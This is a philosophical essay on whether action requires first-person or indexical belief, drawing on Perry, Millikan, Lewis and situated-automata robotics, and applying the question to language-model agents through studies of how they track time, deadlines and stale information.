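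The argument is weaker at a later step. Morgan accepts that Ofra's body can select her shoulder movements without her thinking about them, so why couldn't it also select when to start? Morgan answers in an earlier paper that bodies learn by repetition, and that three o'clock on a given day happens only once. But quiet moments and stiff backs recur, and a body could learn to start the exercise when they do. Morgan adds that the body would still need to issue a motor instruction involving "now". But a nerve signal doesn't specify a time, and the muscle contracts when the signal arrives. If that is enough to involve "now", then action may need no more than a state that takes effect when it occurs.

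### Whether the time of a thought can stand for the time of an event

Millikan thinks that the professor's new thought is a state of roughly this kind. On her account, he combines "I am going to the meeting at noon" with "It is now noon" and gets "I am now going to the meeting", which both represents what he is doing and makes him do it. Millikan admits that this thought differs from @RM in one respect. A thinker has only one self to think of as @RM, but she thinks of many different times as now. Which time she means depends on when she has the thought, so the thought seems very much like an indexical.

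Her reply draws an analogy with scale drawings. A centimetre may stand for a metre on a building plan, a millimetre on a drawing of a small insect, and a centimetre on a cross-stitch pattern. Nobody would call the pattern indexical because a length on it stands for the same length in the cloth. In the same way, the time of a beaver's splash stands for the time of the danger, and the time of the professor's thought stands for the time of the meeting. If he gets the time wrong and later thinks again that the meeting is now, he has a different thought, just as moving the dot for Chicago on a map makes a different representation.

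Morgan argues that Millikan's treatment of "I" can't extend to "now". If the same inner item occurs at three o'clock and again at eight, it refers each time to the time at which it occurs, so it is an indexical. If each occasion has its own item instead, no item can recur, so none can be a name or have the standing link to action that @RM has.

Millikan would probably say that the same *kind* of thought recurs and is linked to action, while its time varies like a length on a drawing. Morgan would call such a thought indexical, because on Morgan's definition an attitude is indexical if it is about something because of how that thing is related to it. Millikan also requires that the thinker use the relation to identify the thing, and the professor gets up without checking when his thought is occurring. They disagree about the word "indexical", but both hold that the professor will stay in his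 chair without the thought. Millikan has redescribed the belief that Morgan calls essential to action, but she has not shown how an agent could act without it.

Millikan's account is still useful because it explains when an agent needs no symbol for the present. A beaver's splash ends at once and the beavers that hear it dive immediately, so the time of the splash can indicate when there is danger. If beavers could record a splash and play it back a week later, they would need to know when it was made. Similarly, if the sentence "the meeting is starting now" stays in an agent's transcript, a later reader has to find out when it was written, and by Millikan's test that "now" is an indexical.

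### When the harness settles the time

A language model does nothing between calls. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) states that the model "observes tokens, not elapsed time." According to *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), it can judge how long it was on standby only from its new input, such as the text's length or any times it mentions. While it writes, it could at best estimate how much time has passed from how much it has written.

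For many actions this doesn't matter. The harness runs `systemctl restart nginx` as soon as the model has written it, so the command needs no time, just as it needs no subject. Morgan's argument relies on the fact that intentions can wait, and a tool call normally doesn't. (It may do so if the harness needs a person's approval. If she is at lunch, the restart could come an hour later, when the server is busy.)

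Scheduling an action for later requires a clock, but the model doesn't have to read it. If the user wants the restart at noon, the model can pass the command to `at`, a Linux program that runs commands at a set time. This is delegation in Morgan's sense, since the model acts when it schedules the job and does nothing at noon. Similarly, the professor could ask a colleague to fetch him. A harness can also call the model when a long job finishes, so the model doesn't have to judge whether it has waited long enough.

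Agents do less well when the harness supplies the occasions to act but leaves the model to decide what is due. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) ran eight models through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step the agent continued an everyday activity and decided whether any earlier task, such as taking medicine at 21:00, was now due. It could see the clock only by asking. Some versions added a "heartbeat", a regular reminder to check. The score penalises both missed tasks and actions that weren't due, and 100 is perfect. The average was 60.0 without reminders, 57.8 with a reminder every simulated half hour, and 65.1 when agents could choose whether to have reminders. Agents took 489 actions that weren't due with half-hourly reminders, and 199 without them. The models, the best of which was GPT-5.4, are no longer the newest. But the result makes sense for any model, because a reminder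 gives an agent an occasion to act without any information about whether a task is due.

### Stale results and deadlines

An agent may also have to judge whether something it looked up earlier is still true. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, wrote conversations in which a user returns to such a fact after a shorter or longer gap, and asked people whether the agent should check again. They scored 18 models as follows:

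- score = ½ (share of "check again" cases in which the model checked + share of "don't bother" cases in which it didn't)

Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 percent. Most models responded to the timestamps by checking more often in both kinds of case. They also checked more in longer conversations, as if responding to the number of turns instead of the elapsed time. Fewer than 4 percent of the reasoning traces from six Qwen models contained a timestamp. Training smaller models on the human judgments improved them greatly, so the weakness is not inherent to language models.

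Studies of deadlines give similar results. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. The copies reached a deal in 4 percent of negotiations when they were told only the time limit at the start, and in 32 percent when they were told the seconds remaining at every turn. When the limit was a number of turns, they reached a deal at least 98 percent of the time, so they were able to negotiate. A repeated reminder to act with urgency because the deadline was approaching worked better than the countdown, although it contained no numbers.

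Some newer models do much better with a clock, but others do not. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, told agents to work on a task for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra stopped within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39 percent, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 percent. All of them could check the time. In one run, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a question. It thought for ten minutes, looked at the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. It knew how long it had and could read the clock, but it started counting from its first look.

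The researchers also asked agents how long a finished run had taken. Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 1.07 when the transcript contained timestamps and similar cues, and by a factor of 5.38 after the researchers removed them. Without the cues, Fable and Astra were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.6. Much of the agents' apparent sense of time therefore comes from reading these cues.

### What a timestamp adds

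*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Perry's professor example. A user books an appointment, such as a medical check-up on 6 May, and saves notes on how to prepare. On 5 June the user returns to the conversation and asks the agent, which has a clock tool, how to plan the evening. The four models, out of five, that showed their reasoning checked the clock in 105 of 112 conversations after the appointment.

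Su and colleagues then looked at 346 answers from these models in which the time was available. The reasoning mentioned that the date had passed in 342 of them, yet 120 answers still treated the appointment as upcoming. In 116 answers the model did both. The models differed a great deal, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never did this and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did it in 58 of 87 cases. Other versions gave all five models more help:

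| What the agent received | Treated the appointment as upcoming with only a clock tool | Treated it as upcoming with the help |
|---|---|---|
| The current date, in the user's message | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| A clock reading already in the conversation | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| Both dates, and whether the appointment had passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

So a timestamp, which records when somebody sent a message or read a clock, is another fact that the agent has to connect to the present. The model must take the latest timestamp as roughly now, which is normally safe because the harness runs the model soon afterwards. It must then compare that time with the date of the appointment and adjust its advice accordingly. The four models that showed their reasoning got at least 69 of 70 simple date questions right, so arithmetic was not the problem. Two of them usually failed to adjust their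 advice.

On Prosser's undemanding notion of belief, those models' advice to prepare for the appointment suggests that they believed it was still to come. An essentialist can therefore say that they never acquired the present-tense belief that it was over, whatever their reasoning contained. Someone else can say that they had this belief but it did not affect their advice. Either way, the sentence "the date has passed" did not play the role that Millikan gives the professor's thought, which is to get him out of his chair.

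The old notes may have made matters worse. They included a plan to rest "tonight" and go on preparing "tomorrow", and some answers repeated it almost word for word. Su and colleagues suggest that the models read these words as referring to the day of the new question. They didn't test this, but the mistake is one we would expect when a transcript from an earlier day contains indexicals.

In another of the experiment's conditions, the user asked for advice as of a named date 30 days after the appointment, and none of the 69 answers treated the appointment as upcoming. A named date is not an indexical, but it was enough here, which counts against reading the last row of the table as evidence that the agents needed to be given a present-tense belief. The harness runs the model just after the user writes, so advice that suits the date of the message will normally suit the present too. If the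 harness held the answer back for a month, nothing in the model would correct it.

An engineer could also leave the time out of the text. *ChronoState* (2026) describes a language model that receives the elapsed time as a number through a hidden channel, separate from its prompt. Because the transcript never contains the time, a later reader can't mistake an old value for the present one. The model must still adjust its behavior to the number, which is where the models with visible clocks went wrong.

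## Whether a machine with no self-representation has beliefs about itself

A language model that receives the elapsed time through a hidden channel has information about the present, although nothing in its transcript stands for the present. Several other agents have information about themselves in the same way. Pengi has no symbol for the player, and the gripper bolted to a bench has no symbol for itself. Critics of the essential indexical thesis treat such agents as evidence that action doesn't need first-person belief. A defender can reply that these agents do have first-person beliefs, because a belief need not involve an inner symbol for the believer. Whether this reply works depends on what a belief is, and people trying to build robots did some of the most exact work on that question.

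### What a wall sensor can know

In the 1980s, most AI researchers held that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence that states the fact, or can derive one by logic. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, contrasted this with a view on which knowledge is a relation between the states of a machine and the states of its environment. The view became known as situated-automata theory. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, applied it to digital machines, which on this view can have knowledge without storing any sentences. The core definition can be put like this:

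- W is the set of possible situations, meaning all the ways the machine and its surroundings could be, given how they work
- s(w) is the state that the machine is in in situation w
- in situation w, the machine carries the information that p if p is true in every situation w′ in W for which s(w′) = s(w)

Suppose a robot runs along a corridor of ten squares and always faces the wall beyond square 10. It has one sensor, which gives 1 when the wall is directly ahead and 0 otherwise, and that bit is its whole inner state. W then contains ten situations, one for each square.

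| Bit | Where the robot could be | Information the state carries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square 10 | There is a wall directly ahead of this robot |
| 0 | Squares 1 to 9 | There is no wall directly ahead of this robot |

The robot's only state is one bit, which is 1 when a wall is ahead of the robot and 0 otherwise. The bit is 0 on both square 4 and square 5, so it doesn't carry the information that the robot is on square 4. When the bit is 1, it does carry information about the robot, because the wall is ahead of the robot. But a single bit has no parts, so no part of it stands for the robot.

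The information the bit carries also depends on which situations are possible. If people sometimes leave boxes in the corridor and the sensor reacts to them, a 1 carries only the information that there is a wall or a box ahead, although nothing inside the robot has changed. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi 1986) calls this an "external" notion of knowledge and argues that its properties depend on what we assume about the system.

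### From a description to a circuit

Engineers had a practical reason to like this definition. A robot that works out what is true by deriving sentences from other sentences is often too slow for a world that keeps changing. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, describe Ruler, a programming language whose compiler does the deriving in advance. The programmer writes rules about how the environment behaves and chooses which conditions the machine should track. The compiler works backwards from those conditions, looking for ways to prove them, and produces a circuit that updates its state in a fixed amount of time at each clock tick.

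For the corridor robot, suppose the sensor now sometimes fails to detect the wall, so that a 0 shows nothing. A programmer could write two rules:

1. If the sensor gives 1, there is a wall directly ahead of the robot.
2. If there was a wall directly ahead of the robot at the last tick, and the robot hasn't moved since, there is a wall directly ahead of it now.

A circuit for tracking the wall needs an OR gate, an AND gate, an inverter and a delay that holds the last value:

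- wall(t) = sensor(t) OR (wall(t − 1) AND NOT moved(t))

The wall wire starts at 0. It changes to 1 only when the sensor gives 1, and rule 1 guarantees that there is a wall ahead in that case. If the sensor then gives 0, the wire stays at 1 only if the robot hasn't moved, and rule 2 guarantees that the wall is still ahead. So whenever the wire is at 1, there is a wall ahead, even if the sensor has just missed it.

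The programmer's two rules mention the robot, but no wire or gate in its circuit stands for it. The rules need a word for the robot because they could have been about any machine, but the circuit is connected to only one robot's sensor and motors, so it can work without a symbol for that robot.

The same account can cover goals. In Rosenschein and Kaelbling's scheme, for an agent with one overall goal N, having a further goal P means carrying the information that P implies N. If the robot's overall goal is to stay undamaged, it has the goal of stopping at the wall when its state carries the information that stopping there will keep it undamaged. So, in this sense, it can have goals for itself without having a symbol for itself.

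### Perry's Z-landers and the unstated subject

John Perry's *Thought without Representation*, published the same year (1986), offers a philosophical counterpart to this idea. Perry had planned to play tennis one morning in Palo Alto, but he went back to sleep when his son looked out of the window and said "It is raining". The remark was true only because it was raining in Palo Alto, yet no word in it stands for Palo Alto. Perry calls the town an *unarticulated constituent* of what his son said.

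Perry thinks the same can be true of thoughts. The Z-landers, who never leave Z-land, have thoughts about rain that *concern* Z-land, since they are true or false depending on the weather there. Nothing in these thoughts stands for Z-land, and nothing needs to, because the windows that Z-landers close when it rains are in Z-land too. As with Millikan's bees and their hive, a thinker can leave out what never varies:

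- a traveller's belief: Raining(place, time)
- a Z-lander's belief: Raining(time), which is true if it is raining in Z-land at that time

The corridor robot's state similarly leaves out the robot. Perry's distinction allows for the state's accuracy to depend on this particular robot even though the robot has no self-representation.

*The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* rejects Perry's account of "It's raining". It argues that the sentence expresses a proposition with no location in it, and that listeners look for a location because they care where the rain is. This may be right about sentences, but it doesn't transfer well to the robot. If the robot's state had a content with no subject, that content would be something like "there is a wall ahead of something", which is nearly always true. If a faulty sensor gave 1 in the middle of the corridor, we could not call the state mistaken, although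 a mistaken state is the natural explanation for why the robot stopped there.

Prosser has a different doubt. We can count the parts of a sentence and find that one is missing, but it is less clear how to do this for a thought, and even less clear for an experience. When someone sees a cat behind railings, the experience seems to include the whole cat, although the railings hide part of it, so perhaps an experience can also include the viewer without showing the viewer. Prosser therefore prefers to count pieces of information. To judge that Smith is near, I need only one piece, which is how far away Smith is, but to judge that Smith is near somebody else, I need to know where both of them are. By this count the robot needs only one piece of information, which it has.

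Prosser also denies that a state with an unstated subject is indexical, because no part of it changes reference with context. So even if the robot has a first-person belief, that belief need not be indexical.

### Thermostats and the intentional stance

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that ascribing beliefs to even very simple machines is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He held that a thermostat may believe the room is too cold, too hot or all right, but he ascribed to it no beliefs about anything else, including its own beliefs. None of the three beliefs refers to the thermostat, though "the room" means the room the thermostat is in.

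The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we can predict a thing's behaviour from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote his view that a system whose behaviour we can predict well in this last way "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". They explain that, for philosophers like Dennett, a system qualifies only if treating it as a believer explains it better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact. This condition seems to exclude thermometers. The corridor robot probably fails it too, since four components explain everything it does. A coding agent probably passes, because nobody could predict its next command from a description of its circuits.

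Neither view clearly supports ascribing *first-person* beliefs. Suppose the robot is robot 7, and compare two explanations of why it stops:

- It believes that robot 7 is facing a wall, and it wants robot 7 not to hit a wall.
- It believes what we would express as "I am facing a wall", and it wants what we would express as "I don't hit a wall".

Suppose robot 7 stops whenever its sensor gives 1, which indicates a wall ahead. We could explain this impersonally, by saying it believes that robot 7 is facing a wall, or we could say it believes that it is itself facing a wall. Both explanations predict that it will stop, and its behaviour can't favour one over the other as long as everything it learns about itself comes through its own sensor. But suppose an engineer gives it a radio and a memory, and someone broadcasts "Robot 7 is facing a wall". If the robot stores the message, repeats it when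 asked and drives on, yet stops when its own sensor gives 1, then the impersonal explanation wrongly predicts that the message will stop it. We then have reason to distinguish what the robot believes about robot 7 from what it believes about itself. If it stops in both cases, the impersonal explanation is enough.

The intentional stance therefore supports ascribing first-person beliefs mainly to agents that can receive the same fact in two forms and respond differently to each, like Perry in the supermarket but unlike the thermostat.

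### Lewis's definition applied to the robot

A definition can supply the first-person reading when behaviour doesn't. David Lewis held that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. We can rewrite the definition of carried information to match, by considering every machine that could be in the state:

- machine i carries the information "I am F" if every possible machine in the same state as i is F

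Suppose an engineer builds robot 9 to the same design and puts it in an identical corridor. On the original definition, applied to robot 7, a bit of 1 carries the information that robot 7 is facing a wall. On the rewritten definition it doesn't, because robot 9 could be in the same state while robot 7 was on square 4. All that robots in this state have in common is that they are facing a wall. So the robot has information about robot 7 on the original definition, but none that is especially first-personal, whereas on the rewritten one it has first-person information but no information that it is robot 7.

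Both definitions describe the same bit in the same corridor. An engineer might use the original definition to learn what this bit shows about this robot, or the rewritten one to learn what such a bit shows about any robot of that kind. Nothing inside the robot determines which of these is the right question to ask.

On the rewritten definition, any machine whose states depend on its surroundings has first-person information, and so do its parts. Rosenschein and Kaelbling analyse a machine by modelling its components, down to individual gates and delays, as agents that pass information to one another. The delay in the wall circuit would then carry something like "my robot was facing a wall one tick ago". If carrying information were enough for belief, action would require first-person belief, but a quartz clock would also have first-person beliefs.

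Lewis's definition of belief comes close to the "definitional tautology" that Cappelen and Dever warned about when discussing their robot Robbie. It differs slightly from the definition they had in mind, since it makes all beliefs first-personal, whether or not they lead to action. But it similarly protects the thesis that agents need indexical beliefs to act.

Cappelen and Dever also complain that their opponents struggle to explain what thinking of something "in a first-person way" amounts to, and they take this as a sign that there is nothing to explain. The rewritten definition gives a precise explanation, but it applies even to thermometers. It also fits their suspicion that people treat first-person content as a "magical black box" in which they can always discover one more difference between two agents who were supposed to be alike. On the rewritten definition, such a difference is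 very easy to find, because two machines in different states nearly always carry different first-person information, whatever else they share.

According to Prosser, Cappelen and Dever also argue that we can restate Lewis's pairs of a world and an individual as ordinary propositions about that individual, so that Lewis's theory depends entirely on self-ascription, which he doesn't adequately explain. Prosser accepts this, and suggests that first-person redundancy may be a "distant cousin" of self-ascription. The corridor robot's bit is a clear example of a first-person redundant state, since the robot can use it without any separate information about itself. So the robot seems to satisfy Prosser's version of the thesis, whether or not we say it believes anything.

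### Why belief takes more than carried information

Unlike a belief, information as Rosenschein and Kaelbling define it can't be false. If a bit in a robot's state is ever 1 when there is no wall, it doesn't carry the information that there is a wall. A robot that stops in front of a curtain therefore hasn't made a mistake about a wall, because its state only carried the information that there was a wall or a curtain.

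The 1990 report by Rosenschein and Kaelbling describes a probabilistic version of the theory that leaves room for error. A state can then make a condition highly probable without guaranteeing it. But this version has a complication, because a condition that is highly probable given the state of one component may be highly improbable given the states of others. Suppose that on 100 occasions when the wall sensor gives 1, there is a wall on 90 and a curtain on 10. On eight of these occasions a second sensor also detects a draught, and only one of the eight involves a wall:

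- probability of a wall, given the wall sensor: 90/100 = 90 percent
- probability of a wall, given both sensors: 1/8 = 12.5 percent

If "believes" means "is in a state that makes it at least 80 percent probable", the wall sensor believes there is a wall, but the robot that contains it doesn't. In the report's approach, the designer limits how far this probability can change as more of the agent's state is taken into account. This is a sensible way to build a robot, but it makes what the robot "believes" depend partly on the designer's choices.

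Carried information also includes too much. If p is true in every situation that fits the machine's state, so is everything that follows from p. The robot's state therefore carries the information that there is either a wall or an elephant ahead, along with every theorem of arithmetic. Logicians call this problem logical omniscience. Seel (1991), in *The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems*, argues that it arises when researchers attribute the formal properties of a logic to agents that are supposed to reason with formulas, but finds that it comes back in a new form for fast-reacting systems that don't use formulas.

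This matters for first-person belief because the dispute began with two ways of thinking about one person. If robot 7 is the oldest robot in the building in every situation in W, then a state that carries the information that robot 7 is facing a wall also carries the information that the oldest robot is. A person could believe one of these and doubt the other, so a notion of belief that can't distinguish them is badly suited to explaining what Perry learned when he stopped his cart.

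Cappelen and Dever's example of a company suggests that information must have a role in a system to count as that system's belief. They hold that Apple knows Samsung's earnings if it has a file containing the figure, or an employee whose job is to track it. If the same employee happens to know IBM's earnings, Apple doesn't know them, because that figure has no role in how the company works. By the same reasoning, a wire that goes to 1 in front of walls but isn't connected to anything else would carry information without giving the robot a belief. This requirement is close to Millikan's view that what a representation means depends on the system that uses it. It doesn't require a self-representation, since the motors can use the signal from a connected wall wire without one.

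### What theories of belief imply for language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find that almost all the main philosophical theories of belief they consider suggest that language agents can have beliefs and desires. A language agent, in their sense, is a language model inside a larger program that lets it observe, remember and plan. Their main example comes from a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, in which agents built on GPT-3.5 lived in a simulated town called Smallville. The program gave each agent a written backstory and recorded its observations in a file called a memory stream. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them, and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this behavior would be very hard to explain without mentioning the goal.

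They don't discuss first-person belief in particular, but each theory has consequences for it:

| Theory | What it takes to believe that p | Consequence for first-person belief |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism (Robert Stalnaker, Ruth Barcan Marcus) | Being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if p were true | An impersonal p will often do |
| Interpretationism (Donald Davidson, Dennett) | Behaving in a way that makes sense as the behaviour of someone who believes that p | "I" is justified where it improves the explanation |
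| Wide dispositionalism (Eric Schwitzgebel) | Also being disposed to have certain conscious experiences | Without experience, an agent is at most a borderline believer, about itself or anything else |
| Representationalism | Having an inner representation that means that p and plays the right role | A belief about oneself normally needs an inner item that stands for oneself |

On Stalnaker's theory, the corridor robot might believe that robot 7 is facing a wall, because its stopping tends to satisfy its desire that robot 7 stay undamaged in a world where robot 7 is facing a wall. Someone who watches on a camera, wants the same thing and presses a stop button would have the same belief. So an undemanding theory of belief doesn't by itself make beliefs first-personal. The defender also needs Lewis's step, or some other reason to treat an unstated subject as a first-person one.

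Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think representationalism deserves special emphasis because most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of it. Representationalism rules out first-person belief in the corridor robot fairly easily, but the Smallville agents are a harder case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the best candidate for an agent's belief that P is a sentence in its memory stream that means P, and that the best candidate for its desire that P is a sentence of the form "You desire that P".

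That sentence contains an indexical, but the indexical may have little effect on the agent's behaviour. The program gives the model only one agent's memories at a time, which already determines whose goals they are, so an engineer could probably replace "You desire that" with the heading "Goals" and get similar behaviour. The indexical is more likely to matter when the file also reports what other people have said about the agent. If a neighbour's message reads "Maria promised to bring the cake", an agent called Maria has to connect the name with its own plans before it will bring one. On a representationalist theory, that connection would be a good candidate for a first-person belief.

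### Quasi-beliefs

The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to discuss such agents without first settling what belief is. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes that p. Interpretationists define belief this way, but Chalmers doesn't offer the definition as a theory of belief. He says that quasi-beliefs are easy to have and need not involve any mental state. A Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-belief about the shape of the apartment and a quasi-desire to cover it.

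By the same definition, some quasi-beliefs are first-person. A Roomba that returns to its dock when its battery runs low behaves as if it believed "I am nearly out of power". A coding agent that finishes a job and reports "I've restarted the web server" behaves as if it believed what it reported. An essentialist could therefore claim that every agent that acts has first-person quasi-beliefs. Cappelen and Dever could agree without changing their position, because the definition of a quasi-belief doesn't require any first-person state inside the agent.

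Chalmers also asks what has the quasi-beliefs when someone talks to a language model. He favours the *thread*, a series of running instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. He rejects the trained model, and also any particular piece of hardware, since a conversation can move between machines from one message to the next. On his view, the coding agent's "I" would refer to the thread, and its report would be true if an earlier instance in the series had requested the restart.

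In a blog post that quotes Chalmers's paper at length, Congdon thinks the thread is less definite than it looks. Some systems send different messages in one conversation to different models, and in principle an engineer could switch models at every token. Congdon suggests that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens. That would be a problem for first-person quasi-beliefs about the past, because something that lasts for one token can't have restarted a server.

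Congdon also objects that a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, for instance by telling it to act as a villain. Congdon thinks we are then describing a prediction that depends heavily on context rather than a psychological state, and that it may be better to say models "predict" and "steer" than that they believe and desire. The objection is strongest against a model's descriptions of its own character and weaker against the beliefs that guide tool use. A model playing a villain still has to write `systemctl restart nginx` to restart nginx, so its quasi-belief about what the command does should stay the same.

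### Which part of the dispute is verbal

How much "belief" requires is partly a choice, and so is how much "action" requires. An essentialist who hears that the corridor robot acts without a first-person belief can answer that stopping at a wall isn't really action. Cappelen and Dever grant much the same about Robbie before it has goals. The thesis that action requires first-person belief gets a different verdict for each combination of choices:

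| | Belief needs only carried information | Belief needs an inner representation of its subject |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a wall is action | True, if an unstated subject counts as first-personal | False, because the corridor robot has no self-representation |
| Action needs goals and reasoning | True, on the same condition | Not settled by definition |

Two people may therefore agree about everything that happens in the corridor and still disagree about whether the robot has first-person beliefs. One uses "first-person belief" for any state whose accuracy depends on which agent is in it, while the other uses it only for states that contain something standing for the agent. Prosser treats what to call such states as a matter of terminology, and that seems right for this robot.

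The dispute is no longer just about definitions once the agent has goals, can reason, and gets information about itself in more than one form. Suppose the engineer gives robot 7 a planner and a list of the day's jobs, one of which reads "Robot 7: clear the boxes from the corridor". Whether the robot clears the boxes, passes the job to another robot or does nothing depends on how it is built, not on which definition we choose. If it does clear them, an engineer can look for what connects the name on the list to the robot's motors. That might be an entry in the planner, which would be a self-representation. It might also be a filter in the radio that deletes every line not addressed to robot 7, in which case the planner needs no information about whose jobs they are.
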